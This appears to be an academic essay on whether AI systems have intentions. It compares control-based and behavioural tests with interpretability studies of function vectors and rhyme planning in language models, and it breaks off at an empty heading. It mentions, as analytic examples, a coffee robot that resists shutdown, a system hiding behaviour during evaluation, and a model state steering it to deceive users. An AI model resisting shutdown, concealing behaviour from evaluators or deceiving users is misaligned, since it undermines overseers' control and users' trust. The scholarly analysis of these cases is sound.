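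List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, begins by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to regard a system as an intentional agent, one that pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. On his view, if we can explain the system's behaviour well only by describing it as such an agent, that is evidence that it is one. He compares this evidence to a driving licence, which is evidence that someone can drive but is not what their ability consists in.

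For free will, List also requires that the agent can choose between alternatives and that its intentional states control what it does. He explains control as difference-making. A committee member's intention to vote "yes" controls their arm if they would not have raised it without that intention, and would still have raised it with that intention in other similar circumstances. This requirement is weaker than the control conception's because it does not mention correction during the action. A robot that follows a fixed sequence of steps could meet it if the robot would not have moved without that sequence.

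List's test does not require planning either. An agent has to consider its options in some sense, but he allows that this can be fast and instinctive. The cat probably passes, since its hunger, the pigeon and the dog together explain behaviour that would otherwise look disconnected. A thermostat probably fails, for the reason Jonathan Bennett gave. So whether a system with control but no planning passes depends on how varied its behaviour is.

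### What a control intention leaves out

A system with a control intention need not act for reasons. The robot turns left because a door is shut, but it does not regard the shut door as counting in favour of turning left. Patrick Butlin argues that some learning systems act for reasons because they represent the outcomes of their actions and how valuable those outcomes are. Dung replies that this is only goal-directed control. He thinks it would be enough for a system to have beliefs and be able to reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them, though he leaves open whether there are other ways to act for reasons.

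The control conception also does not require an agent to endorse what it does. A smoker who wishes she did not want cigarettes may still go out to buy some, guided to the shop by her intention. O'Brien describes a worry that theories which explain actions by mental causes fit only cases like the smoker's, where the agent is alienated from the action. O'Brien imagines a computer that suppresses one of its built-in desires 80% of the time and acts on it otherwise. The designer does not determine what the computer does on any occasion, but it is still unclear whether the computer is in charge or is just the place where these things happen.

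The robot also lacks self-knowledge, and the control conception does not require even a crude version of it. An engineer could make the robot display its stored destination, which it could do without watching where it was going. That would be a crude version of the knowledge Anscombe describes, though the robot would not grasp why it was going there.

Responsibility usually requires much of what the definition leaves out. List points out that judges distinguish a premeditated crime from harm that a sleepwalker causes, and he thinks a sleepwalker does not meet his conditions for free will. Finding a control intention does not settle whether anyone is to blame, as in the case of Kenneth Parks.

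## Definitions that read intention from behaviour

The control conception defines an intention by what a state does inside a system. A rival approach infers a system's intentions from what it chooses and what it would choose in other situations, without looking at its internal states. Some older AI programs listed their intentions in their code, where an investigator could read them, as Cano Córdoba notes in *Towards Responsible AI* (2025). Trained neural networks contain no such list, but anyone can observe their behaviour, which makes the rival approach practical.

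### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance applies the laws of physics to what it is made of. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that it works as designed, and can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will do whatever serves its goals. They might predict that a chess computer won't take a knight because it knows that it would then lose a rook and doesn't want to. They assume perfect rationality at first and revise downward as necessary.

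Dennett had earlier treated this as a pragmatic matter. In a passage quoted in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), he writes that some computers are undeniably intentional systems, whether or not they can really have thoughts or desires. *True Believers* goes further, calling anything whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts reliably and in detail "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) counts any such system as an intentional system "whatever its innards".

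Dennett applies the strategy to clams, to apple trees, which he treats as cautious about concluding that it is spring, and even to lightning, which an electrician told him always wants the best way to ground. The strategy is less helpful for separating what an agent intends from what it merely brings about. If a woman walks to a shop for milk, she comes home with milk and slightly more worn shoes. An observer could have predicted both, but she intended only to get the milk.

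### What a choice was for

*The Reasons that Agents Act* offers a test for intention. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if an alternative would have been just as good for the agent had that alternative also been guaranteed to cause the outcome.

Suppose going out takes the woman 2 units of effort and gets her milk worth 5, for a net value of 3. Staying in is worth 0, so she goes out. To find out why, we change what staying in would bring her.

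| | Going out | Staying in |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | 5 − 2 = 3 | 0 |
| If staying in also guaranteed milk | 3 | 5 |
| If staying in also guaranteed worn shoes | 3 | 0 |

Suppose a woman goes out, gets milk and wears down her shoes. If she were guaranteed milk at home, staying in would be at least as good as going out, so she intended to get milk. If her shoes were going to wear down anyway, she would still have a reason to go out, so the wear was a side effect. Now suppose a man burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy a neighbour's car. He would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so its destruction was also a side effect.

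This rough version fails when someone acts for several reasons at once. Suppose the shop also sells bread, and milk and bread are worth 3 each, so going out is worth 3 + 3 − 2 = 4. Staying in is worth 3 if only one is guaranteed at home, which is less than going out, but 6 if both are. The definition therefore allows a set of outcomes to pass the test together, provided that no smaller set would pass. Milk and bread pass together, but worn shoes cannot be added because the set passes without them.

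Chance requires a further refinement. A *setting* is one way that all the chance events could turn out. In full, an agent intends to cause outcomes *o* in setting *e* with action *a* if

1. there is a set of outcomes *y* that includes *o*, and a set of settings *w* that includes *e*, in which the action causes *y*,
2. some other action *a′* would have been at least as good for the agent if it too had been certain to cause *y* in *w*, and
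3. no smaller *y* or *w* would do.

The formal version compares policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation. If *π* is the agent's policy and *π̂* an alternative, the second condition becomes

E[*U* | *π*] ≤ E[*U* | *π̂*, with *y* fixed in *w* as it would be under *π*]

where E[*U*] is expected utility, the average value to the agent over all settings. For the milk this says 3 ≤ 5.

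The refinement about settings has an odd consequence. Suppose a neighbour occasionally brings the woman milk unannounced. On those days she would have had milk whatever she did, so under the definition she does not intentionally cause herself to have it, even if she walks to the shop and buys some. That may be a fair account of what she *caused* intentionally, but she left the house with the same aim as on any other day. On the control conception, her intention is the same whether or not the neighbour comes, because the same state guides her walk.

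*The Reasons that Agents Act* also represents these problems as causal diagrams. A square stands for a decision, a circle for something that chance or the decision affects, and a diamond for the agent's utility. A solid arrow means that one thing causally affects another, and a dotted arrow into a decision means that the agent knows that fact when choosing. The woman's diagram has three routes out of her decision:

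- decision → milk → utility
- decision → worn shoes
- decision → utility (the effort of the trip)

An agent can intend an outcome only if a path runs from the decision through the outcome to the utility. Milk is on such a path, but worn shoes are not. An outcome on a path may still be unintended. If repairing the shoes lowered her utility by 1, an arrow would run from worn shoes to utility, but having worn shoes at home would make staying in worth −1, so she still would not intend the wear. The diagram shows only which outcomes an agent could intend; which of them it does intend depends on the numbers.

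Under this definition, an agent also intends the means to its goals. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, run the espresso machine and avoid being switched off before it finishes. If any of these outcomes were guaranteed, the robot could skip the step that secures it. So a robot that resists being switched off in order to bring the coffee intends to stay on, even if nobody gave it that goal.

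### Testing without knowing what the agent wants

Calculating with 5 and 2 requires knowing the woman's preferences and beliefs, and an investigator does not know these for a trained network. *The Reasons that Agents Act* therefore gives a second, behavioural definition. The investigator arranges for the outcome to happen anyway and sees whether the agent behaves differently. If the woman stays in after hearing that milk is on its way, she intended to get milk. She still goes out after hearing that her shoes will wear out regardless, so she did not intend to wear them out.

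The paper proves that the two definitions agree if the agent is "robustly optimal", meaning that it chooses a best policy however the investigator changes its situation, and if it departs from the alternative policy only when doing so is strictly better. People are often not robustly optimal. A woman who goes to the shop every morning out of habit might go even with milk on the doorstep, and the test would miss her intention. Another might be so upset by the news about her shoes that she stayed at home, and the test would imply that she had meant to wear them out.

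The behavioural definition is also very permissive. A thermostat satisfies it, because it leaves the heating off when the sun heats the room to 20°C anyway. The paper that proposes the definition acknowledges this, but replies that the definition is more appropriate the better a system fits the model of a rational agent.

They apply the behavioural test first to agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and collects a coin that is normally at the far right. Langosco and colleagues had found that an agent trained on such levels ran to the end even when they put the coin directly in front of it. By the behavioural test, it did not intend to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front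 of it, so by the same test it did intend to get the coin. In the original levels, both agents would have appeared equally intent on the coin. Checking every set of outcomes that might include the coin was infeasible, so strictly the experiment shows only that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for the first agent to run right.

The paper also reports tests of GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Asked whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, GPT-4 said to call for emergency help. When told that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended aspirin. The paper treats this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help. In another test, GPT-4 was given the goal of making the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit until the user mentioned a banana, then stopped. When the user said "apple" instead, it kept hinting. These are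 demonstrations with individual conversations, and a model's replies can depend on small details of wording, but the pattern in the banana test is what one would expect from a system with that goal.

A third case is much harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. The paper considers two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it did not intend to teach anyone to make C-4. Or it may have known all along, and the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case the original translation may have been intentional.

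More behavioural tests could help, such as asking GPT-4 what the French text was about. A correct answer would make the first explanation less plausible. But the example shows that an intervention that guarantees an outcome can also change the agent's beliefs or goals, and the definition gives the right answer only if they stay the same. Deciding whether they changed requires some view of what the agent believed beforehand, which the behavioural version was supposed to make unnecessary.

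### The intention quotient

If an investigator has a complete model of the environment, there is another way to assess an agent's choices, which is to compare them with the best and worst possible choices for reaching some outcome. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, proposed a measure of this kind for investigating accidents. Their model, a Markov decision process, lists the possible states of the world, the available actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. For a given state they compute three probabilities of reaching the outcome: *P*max under the policy most likely to reach it, *P*min under the policy least likely to, and *P*agent under the agent's own policy. The intention quotient is

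*ρ* = (*P*agent − *P*min) / (*P*max − *P*min)

and the denominator, which they call the scope of agency, *σ*, measures how much the agent's choices matter.

Suppose a car is approaching a pedestrian. The most careful driving would hit the pedestrian with probability 0.1, the most murderous with probability 0.9, and the car's actual program with probability 0.7. The scope of agency is the difference between the two extremes, 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The quotient is the program's probability minus the lowest probability, divided by the scope of agency, or (0.7 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.75. If the car is instead sliding on ice, the three probabilities are 0.45, 0.55 and 0.55. The quotient is then 1, but this is very weak evidence because the scope of agency is only 0.1. The method therefore weights each state's quotient by its scope of agency, which gives an average of (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 1)/0.9, or about 0.78,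 for the two states.

Cano Córdoba tried this on a simulated crossing with a puddle on the road and a parked truck that blocked the car's view. A program designed to hit the pedestrian when it got the chance had a quotient of 0.73 in the original collision, but its scope of agency was only 0.18, too low to draw a conclusion. So the method generated variations of the collision, changing how slippery the road was, how readily the pedestrian stepped out and whether the truck was there. With these included, the program designed to hit the pedestrian scored 0.86, a reckless one that ignored pedestrians scored 0.53, and a cautious one scored 0.14. Cano Córdoba counted a score above 0.75 as evidence of intention and one below 0.25 as evidence against it, and describes these thresholds as reasonable but arbitrary. Because he built the programs to behave in these three ways, their scores illustrate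 the method more than they validate it.

The quotient can also measure a kind of commitment. An agent is committed to an outcome if, from some point on, its quotient stays high while the outcome is neither almost impossible nor almost certain. This is a probabilistic notion similar to Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal.

A high quotient does not distinguish aims from side effects, though. Going out is the surest way for the woman to wear out her shoes, so her quotient for worn shoes is 1, the same as for milk. An investigator could correct this by including variations in which she already has milk, since she would then stay at home. But the investigator would already have to suspect that milk was the reason. Cano Córdoba therefore claims only to find *evidence* of intention.

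He also discusses a car that misreads speed limit signs, taking 30 for 80. In a 30 km/h zone it accelerates to 80, so its quotient for speeding is high, although it is trying to drive at the limit. He defends this result for purposes of accountability, since for other road users the faulty car is functionally equivalent to one that speeds on purpose. On the control conception the two cars differ because the faulty car's target is the speed on the sign, while the other car's target is a higher speed, so replacing the camera would fix only the faulty car.

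### Scores for intentional behaviour in general

The milk test and the quotient both concern a particular outcome. Pandžić and colleagues instead look for statistical patterns that intentional behaviour should show whatever its goal. They propose conflict, which is the uncertainty about an agent's next action given its environment, and four other measures.

The measure of *control* is high when an agent takes an action that was made less likely by cues in its environment. Suppose a commuter keeps walking on 90% of occasions overall, but on only 45% when there is a banknote on the pavement. If she walks past a banknote, she scores −log₂(0.45/0.9) = 1 bit of resistance to distraction. *Memory* is the information that past actions carry about the next one. *Endogeny* requires that no single event in the environment predicts the next action once the last action is known. *Complexity* is information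 that events carry only in combination. Suppose a machine moves when exactly one of two independent switches is up, and each is up half the time. Knowing the position of one switch doesn't help you predict whether the machine will move, but knowing both lets you predict it with certainty.

No experiment has yet tested the measures on real agents, but Pandžić and colleagues give the scores they expect for four kinds of agent. These include model-free agents, which have learned which actions tend to bring reward, and model-based agents, which predict the results of their actions.

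| Measure | Random agent | Reflex agent | Model-free agent | Model-based agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Control | None | None | Some | Strong |
| Memory | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Endogeny | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Complexity | Low | Low | Medium | High |

They expect a random agent to have low endogeny, which is puzzling because no event predicts what it does, so it satisfies their formula for endogeny perfectly. A music box does well on conflict, memory and endogeny without having any goal, because its next note is hard to predict from the room it is in and easy to predict from the notes before. Only control and complexity count against it. The woman who goes out for milk whenever the fridge is empty plainly intends to get milk, but she does badly on endogeny because a single event predicts her trip.

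Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, want a score that regulators and developers can use. Their Functional Intentionality Test rates a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition (starting things without a prompt), temporal commitment and coherence. The overall score is the average:

FIT = (*P* + *F* + *V* + *T* + *C*) / 5

Scores below 1 are level 0. Level 1 begins at 1, level 2 at 2, level 3 at 3 and level 4 at 3.6. The paper's example is a hypothetical system that drafts contracts over several rounds, revises clauses without being asked and anticipates legal risks. The paper gives it a score of about 3.0, which is level 3, and suggests that a lawyer should have to approve its key clauses.

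An average can hide a low score. A system with 4 on everything else and 0 for purpose would score 3.2 and also be at level 3, though it is hard to see what it could intend. The separate scores are more useful, and Chiappetta and Mahari use them to recommend specific changes, such as limiting a system's memory to reduce its temporal commitment. They describe the test as a proposal that still needs validation. They do not yet know whether different raters would agree, and a system might simulate or hide the relevant behaviour during an evaluation.

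### Where behaviour and control come apart

Suppose the wheeled robot with a map has the kitchen as its stored destination and a battery that lasts one minute. Engineers then build a copy that has an enormous table instead of a map and a stored destination. The table lists every sequence of sensor readings the first robot could receive in a minute, and the movement that robot would make in response to each. The copy looks up its readings and makes the listed movement. If someone shuts a door, the copy goes round by the corridor, just as the original would.

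The case is adapted from Block's argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, yet only one might be intelligent, because they process information differently. His example is a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up stored replies. Block denies that this view is prejudiced in favour of human brains. He says it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that Martians who behaved like us were unintelligent merely because their psychological mechanisms were quite different.

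*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine matters and its internal processes do not. One could say something similar about the robot, for example that its table would run out in a longer test. But both robots stop after a minute, and until then no behavioural test can tell them apart. *The Reasons that Agents Act* represents an agent as a "policy oracle", which is just a mapping from changes in the environment to policies, and both robots have the same one.

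On the control conception, only the first robot intends to reach the kitchen. If an engineer changes its stored destination to the office, everything it does from then on changes accordingly, whereas changing a row in the copy's table alters one movement after one sequence of readings. Nothing in the table can be set to a different target, so to redirect the copy, the engineers would have to work out again what a guided robot would do and rewrite the rows one by one. This is a reply to critics who might argue that the whole table is an internal state with the kitchen as its target.

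A third robot is harder to classify. It has a table for every room and a stored room name that selects one of them. Changing the name from "kitchen" to "office" redirects all its later behaviour, and the selected table corrects its course whenever something gets in the way. Someone who holds the control conception should probably accept that this robot has an intention. The robot with a plain table lacks one because it has no separate state that sets the target, not because it looks up its actions.

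Nobody could build such a table. With ten possible sensor readings and one reading per second, a minute-long run has 10⁶⁰ possible sequences, while the Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms. So if a real machine copes with many different obstacles, it almost certainly has a more compact way of producing its behaviour. Behavioural tests are good evidence of such a method, but they do not show that it includes a stored goal. *The Reasons that Agents Act* cites a result by Richens and Everitt that near-optimal adaptation to changes implies an approximate causal model of the environment. But this means that someone could work out the model from the agent's behaviour, and they could do the same with the table.

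Behaviour can also hide an intention. Suppose somebody crosses the cables to the first robot's wheels, so that it turns right whenever it signals a left turn. It detects that it is getting further off course and signals a sharper turn, which increases the error. It ends up against a wall in the garage, but its destination is still the kitchen and it keeps measuring and replanning as before.

| | Robot with the plain table | Robot with crossed cables |
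|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | Intends to reach the kitchen, because this predicts its movements | Apparently not, unless the observer also credits it with a false belief about its wheels |
| *The Reasons that Agents Act*, subjective definition | No, if the agent's beliefs and preferences must be something inside it | Yes, if its own model shows its commands leading to the kitchen |
| *The Reasons that Agents Act*, behavioural definition | Yes, because it adapts exactly as the guided robot does | No, because the definition covers only outcomes that its policy brings about |
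| Intention quotient | High, because its chance of arriving is the same as the guided robot's | Near 0, which counts as evidence against |
| Pandžić and colleagues | Same scores as the guided robot | No verdict about the kitchen, because the measures do not identify goals |
| Chiappetta and Mahari | Same scores as the guided robot | Probably a low score for purpose |
| Control conception | No, because no state sets the target | Yes, because the stored destination still directs its commands |

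The subjective definition agrees with the control conception in both cases because it also depends on something inside the agent. The disagreement is therefore more about whether behaviour alone can settle the result of the milk test than about the test itself.

A behaviourist could try to accommodate the robot with crossed cables by using Block's distinction between dispositions and capacities. A paralysed woman is not disposed to raise her hand when asked, but she may have the capacity, in the sense that she would raise it if her muscles worked. Likewise, the robot would reach the kitchen if its cables were straight. But describing a capacity involves saying which internal conditions must hold, so a behaviourist who gives this reply can no longer ignore the robot's internal workings.

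The control conception also depends on behaviour. If every robot of this type had left the factory with crossed cables and none had ever reached its stored destination, an engineer might wonder why the stored number counts as a destination. The best answer is that the robot would go there if its wheels responded as the rest of its program assumes. That is a claim about behaviour under other conditions. Some researchers argue more generally that any interpretation of a network's internal states must ultimately rest on behaviour.

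## Whether language models contain states that steer their output

Unlike the robot with a map, a language model has no memory slot labelled "destination", so researchers have to find a pattern of activations that might play this role before they can intervene on it. They have done this for simple tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word, and for the rhyme at the end of a line of verse.

### Moving a task into a new prompt

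If someone gives a language model the text "rich: poor, young: old, big: small, up:", it will usually continue with "down", although the text contains no instruction to give opposites. This is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for an activation that stands for the task itself. They first ran GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on many lists of opposites and averaged its activations at the last token. They then added this average to the activations in layer 12 while the model processed a single new word with no examples. GPT-J gave the opposite 24.3% of the time.

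To find a stronger pattern, they turned to attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. GPT-J has 448 of them. The procedure had five steps:

1. For each head, average its output over many prompts that contain correct examples of a task.
2. Give the model a scrambled prompt, which pairs the example words at random so that they no longer show what the task is.
3. Replace the head's output with the average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
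4. Do this for every head on many tasks, and keep the heads with the largest average rise.
5. For any one task, add together the average outputs of those heads.

Suppose the scrambled prompt leaves the probability of "down" at 0.10, and replacing one head's output raises it to 0.25. That head's effect is 0.15. The sum in step 5 is the function vector for the task:

*v*(task) = Σ (average output of head *h* on the task), over the selected heads *h*

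Todd and colleagues used 10 heads for GPT-J and 100 for the largest model they tested, a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights. They then added each vector to the model's activations about a third of the way through its layers. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including opposites, past tenses and translation into French.

| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Scrambled examples | Scrambled examples, with vector |
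|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures cover only words that the model got right after ten correct examples, so in GPT-J the vector alone did somewhat more than half as well as ten examples would. With no examples, the vectors achieved 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 on 34 further tasks.

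The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J almost never completes "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the opposite of x, but with the vector for opposites it did so 67.7% of the time. With the same vector, it gave the opposite 52.7% of the time even when the sentence asked for a synonym. With the vector for French, it completed "The word 'daily' means" with "tous les jours".

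A function vector appears to do more than make certain words more likely, although some, such as the vector for capital cities, translate directly into a list of relevant words. Todd and colleagues built an artificial vector that favoured the same top 100 words as the vector for opposites, but it achieved only 4.8% accuracy, compared with 48.2% for the real one. The real vectors also had far less effect when the researchers added them in late layers, which suggests that a vector specifies a task and later layers carry it out. This fits the idea that an intention sets the goal for a larger mechanism.

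Later work has found similar vectors in newer models, with uneven effects. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports 96% accuracy for the vector for opposites in a version of Google's Gemma 2, but only 36% for one that reverses the sentiment of a text. In a version of the French model Mistral, a vector for capitalising words achieved 6%. The paper also reports attempts to read the answers from the models' intermediate activations. In Gemma 2, this almost always failed for the task of giving a word's first letter, although the vector for that task worked every time. For reversing sentiment, the answers could be read from the activations, but the vector usually failed. Reading activations alone can therefore miss states that steer output and find others that hardly steer it.

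### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

A function vector usually affects the next word or two. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a state that affects a word further ahead. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. They asked the model for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

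The researchers initially expected the model to write most of the second line without regard to its ending and find a rhyme only at the last word. To check, they used a second network that imitates parts of the model with 30 million *features*. A feature is a component that is inactive most of the time and responds to something recognisable, such as a particular word. They traced which features had contributed to "rabbit" and found important ones at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The end of "grab it" had activated features for rhyming sounds, which had in turn activated features for "rabbit" and for another candidate, "habit".

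The imitation is imperfect, so they tested this finding by changing activations in the model itself.

- When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the middle of the line changed to wording that led up to "habit".
- They suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green", taken from another poem. This affected the last word only if they did it at the line break. The same change at other tokens had no effect.
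- They added "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases.

The effect on the middle of the line is the most important result. The "rabbit" features also promoted the word "like", by way of features for comparisons, whereas a state that only made "rabbit" more likely at the last word would be more like an urge to blurt something out. Adding words also reshaped whole lines. One poem began with the moon's gentle light, and the model's own second line ended in "the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but no longer rhymes. One of the lines that the researchers present as a success for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so that feature may stand for the animal as much as for the word.

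Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. They say their method may have missed such features in the others, or the model may not always plan. Their tracing method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes.

### The search for planning in other models

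*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for saying that a model plans. An internal state must cause the model to produce a particular later word, and the same state must cause it to produce earlier words that prepare for that word. Being able to predict the later word from the activations is not enough. A model that only ever wrote "0, 2, 4, 6" and so on would have predictable later outputs without needing a plan.

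Researchers tested the Qwen-3 family of open models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", so the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. The model with 14 billion weights chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always chose "a". Setting the features that represent the planned noun to zero made a correct "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases the model had got wrong, including in the middle-sized models. This is good evidence of planning, but only for the word after next. On rhyming couplets, the Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom adapted the rest of the line to it.

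Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested more models with simpler methods. They trained a classifier to predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. The classifier worked in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, and better in larger models. They then replaced those activations with ones from a poem that had a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B turned out to rely on the information at the line break, although the other models also contained it there.

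In every model tested in *What's the plan?* (2026), changing the activations at the last word of the first line could change the rhyme. Changing them at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, so in the other models information about the rhyme may pass directly from the last word of one line to the next line. But the state at that last word may simply register how the first line sounds. Changing it would then alter the rhyme in the way that mishearing a question alters someone's answer, so this is weak evidence of anything like an intention. The paper's results on question answering are more persuasive. In all 23 models, pushing the model towards a particular noun as its answer changed the article before the noun to match.

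Planning a word or two ahead therefore seems common. Evidence that a model writes a whole line towards a chosen ending comes mainly from Claude 3.5 Haiku. But planning increased with model size in Qwen-3, and all the open models in these experiments are small by the standards of 2026, so the negative results may not hold for larger ones.

### Williams's five marks

Iwan Williams's *Intention-like representations in language models?* compares function vectors and "output features", such as those for "rabbit", with human intentions. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, the result is mixed. Williams uses five marks of intention, which he also described on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, and the table applies them to both kinds of state.

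| Mark | Example in people | Function vectors | Output features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive function | An intention to put beer in the fridge has the job of getting it there | Some evidence | Some evidence |
| Distality | Someone of 30 can intend to retire at 65 | Fairly strong, over short distances | Fairly strong, over short distances |
| Abstraction | Someone can intend to get a well-paid job without having chosen one | Fairly strong: "give the opposite" does not specify a word | Fairly strong: "rhyme with *it*" does not specify a word |
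| Commitment | Someone who intends to spend the holiday in Denmark has ruled out Thailand | Weak | Weak |
| Planning | Intending to go on holiday leads someone to buy tickets | The experiments did not examine this | Fairly strong |

According to *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026), the evidence that Williams reviews covers targets about ten tokens ahead, a very short distance by human standards. The argument that the model plans is based on how its features interact when it writes the poem. A feature for rhyming with "it" activates features for "rabbit" and "habit", which are both ways to make the rhyme, and the "rabbit" feature then constrains the words that lead up to "rabbit".

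The case for intention is weakest on commitment. An intention should settle on one option, but "rabbit" and "habit" are both active at the line break, and both influence what follows. The system draws each word at random, so a second run could also end differently. Williams allows that researchers may yet find some other state that settles the matter. But he suspects that these models differ from people more deeply, because they activate many features at once and biasing the output may be enough for their tasks.

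The random draw seems the less serious of these problems. Once the model has written "His hunger was like a starving", the word "habit" would make little sense, so the ending is practically settled whatever the draw does. But what settles it is the text already on the page, and the control conception is about internal states. (A man who has painted himself into a corner will also stay there for a while, but he never decided to.)

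Friedman and Duede question whether the influence of "habit" counts against commitment. People often keep a Plan B in mind, and it affects how they carry out Plan A. A couple planning a picnic might choose a park near a café in case it rains, and they are still committed to the picnic. This is a fair point, and a fallback would explain why the line switched to "habit" when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", but so would two states that simply compete. If "habit" is a fallback, it should have little influence while "rabbit" is still achievable, and researchers could test that by strengthening or weakening "habit" alone.

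The six clauses of the control conception do not mention commitment, so a weak result on commitment does not rule out an intention. The result matters more on the stricter version that excludes the chess program, because that version requires that an intention select one of several possible targets. On that version, the "rabbit" state at the line break looks more like a leading candidate for an intention than an intention.

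### Is steering the state's job?

The first of Williams's marks is less secure than the table suggests. A directive state has the *job* of bringing something about, which is different from merely having an effect. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its job. A common historical explanation is that animals have hearts today because pumping blood helped their ancestors survive. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) describes how some philosophers extend this idea to neural networks, treating training as the process that selects internal states and gives them their functions.

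On this view, much depends on how the model was trained. A language model first learns to predict existing text. Suppose that text includes a couplet by a human poet that ends in "rabbit". A model that guesses the ending early will predict the words before it better, so training favours a "rabbit" state at the line break. Because the poet has already finished the poem, this state cannot affect the ending and only helps the model forecast it. When the model later writes its own poem, the system turns its forecasts into text, so the same state steers the line. Williams points out that this steering may be only a convenient side effect. If so, the state was originally closer to a belief about where the text was going than to an intention.

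*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a partial answer by arguing that a model learns to distinguish inputs only because this helps it produce the right outputs. If so, no state in a language model is purely descriptive. The argument fits function vectors well. During training, a state for "give the opposite" would have been useful because it raised the probability of the right next word, and it has the same effect when the model is writing. The argument fits the state for "rabbit" less well, because in training a poet had written the words leading up to the rhyme and the model could not change them.

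Developers also train chatbots by having them write complete answers and rewarding the better ones. If a "rabbit" state led to better poems and the rewards strengthened it for that reason, steering has become part of its job. Williams therefore expects the answer to differ between models. GPT-J learned only from existing text, so on the historical view the case for a directive job is weaker for its function vectors than for similar states in a chatbot. *What's the Plan?* found that steering had a stronger effect in models with further training in following instructions, as one would expect if that training had strengthened states that steer. But such training can also consist of predicting sample answers written by others, so the result does not show that rewards were responsible.

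*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* bases functions on use instead. A system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it for something, and a component gets its function from what it contributes to that purpose, even if nobody knows the component exists. For example, ancient Roman concrete lasted unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know this, but on the paper's account forming those plates was still the minerals' function. Likewise, if people use Claude to write rhyming verse and the "rabbit" state helps by steering a line to its rhyme, then steering is the state's function, however the state arose.

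This view is better than saying that a component's function is whatever it happens to contribute (a "Cummins function"), because it allows a component to malfunction. It also matches what researchers usually want to explain, which is how a model does the things people use it for. And it avoids an awkward consequence of the historical view. If somebody typed a trained model's weights into a new machine by hand, the copy would write exactly the same poems, but on the historical view its states would have no functions because they have no training history.

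Use-based functions fit the control conception poorly in one respect, though. Suppose a model contains a state that steers its answers towards deceiving its users, and nobody deployed the model to deceive them. On the use-based view, deceiving users is not the state's function, but this is the kind of state that an investigator would most want to call an intention. The case resembles the weapon that homes in on innocent people although its designer meant it to do something else.

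The control conception probably needs less than either account. It needs a state that currently sets the target for a process, and the target provides the standard of failure. If the state's target is "rabbit" and the line ends in "night", the line has missed its target, regardless of what anyone wanted from the poem. Whether the state has a target at all depends on something like Ward's test for directive representation, which requires that a state be able to produce the same outcome through different behaviours. The 25 poems are good evidence that the state passes this test, because the same feature often produced the same ending through very different lines.

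A model processes a user's whole message before it writes anything, and function vectors can be active during that stage. They aren't steering any output yet, and may only represent what the examples have in common. The same pattern could therefore be descriptive while the model is processing the message and directive once it starts to write. This is compatible with the control conception, but an investigator who finds such a pattern still has to check when it takes effect.

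### Friedman and Duede's objection

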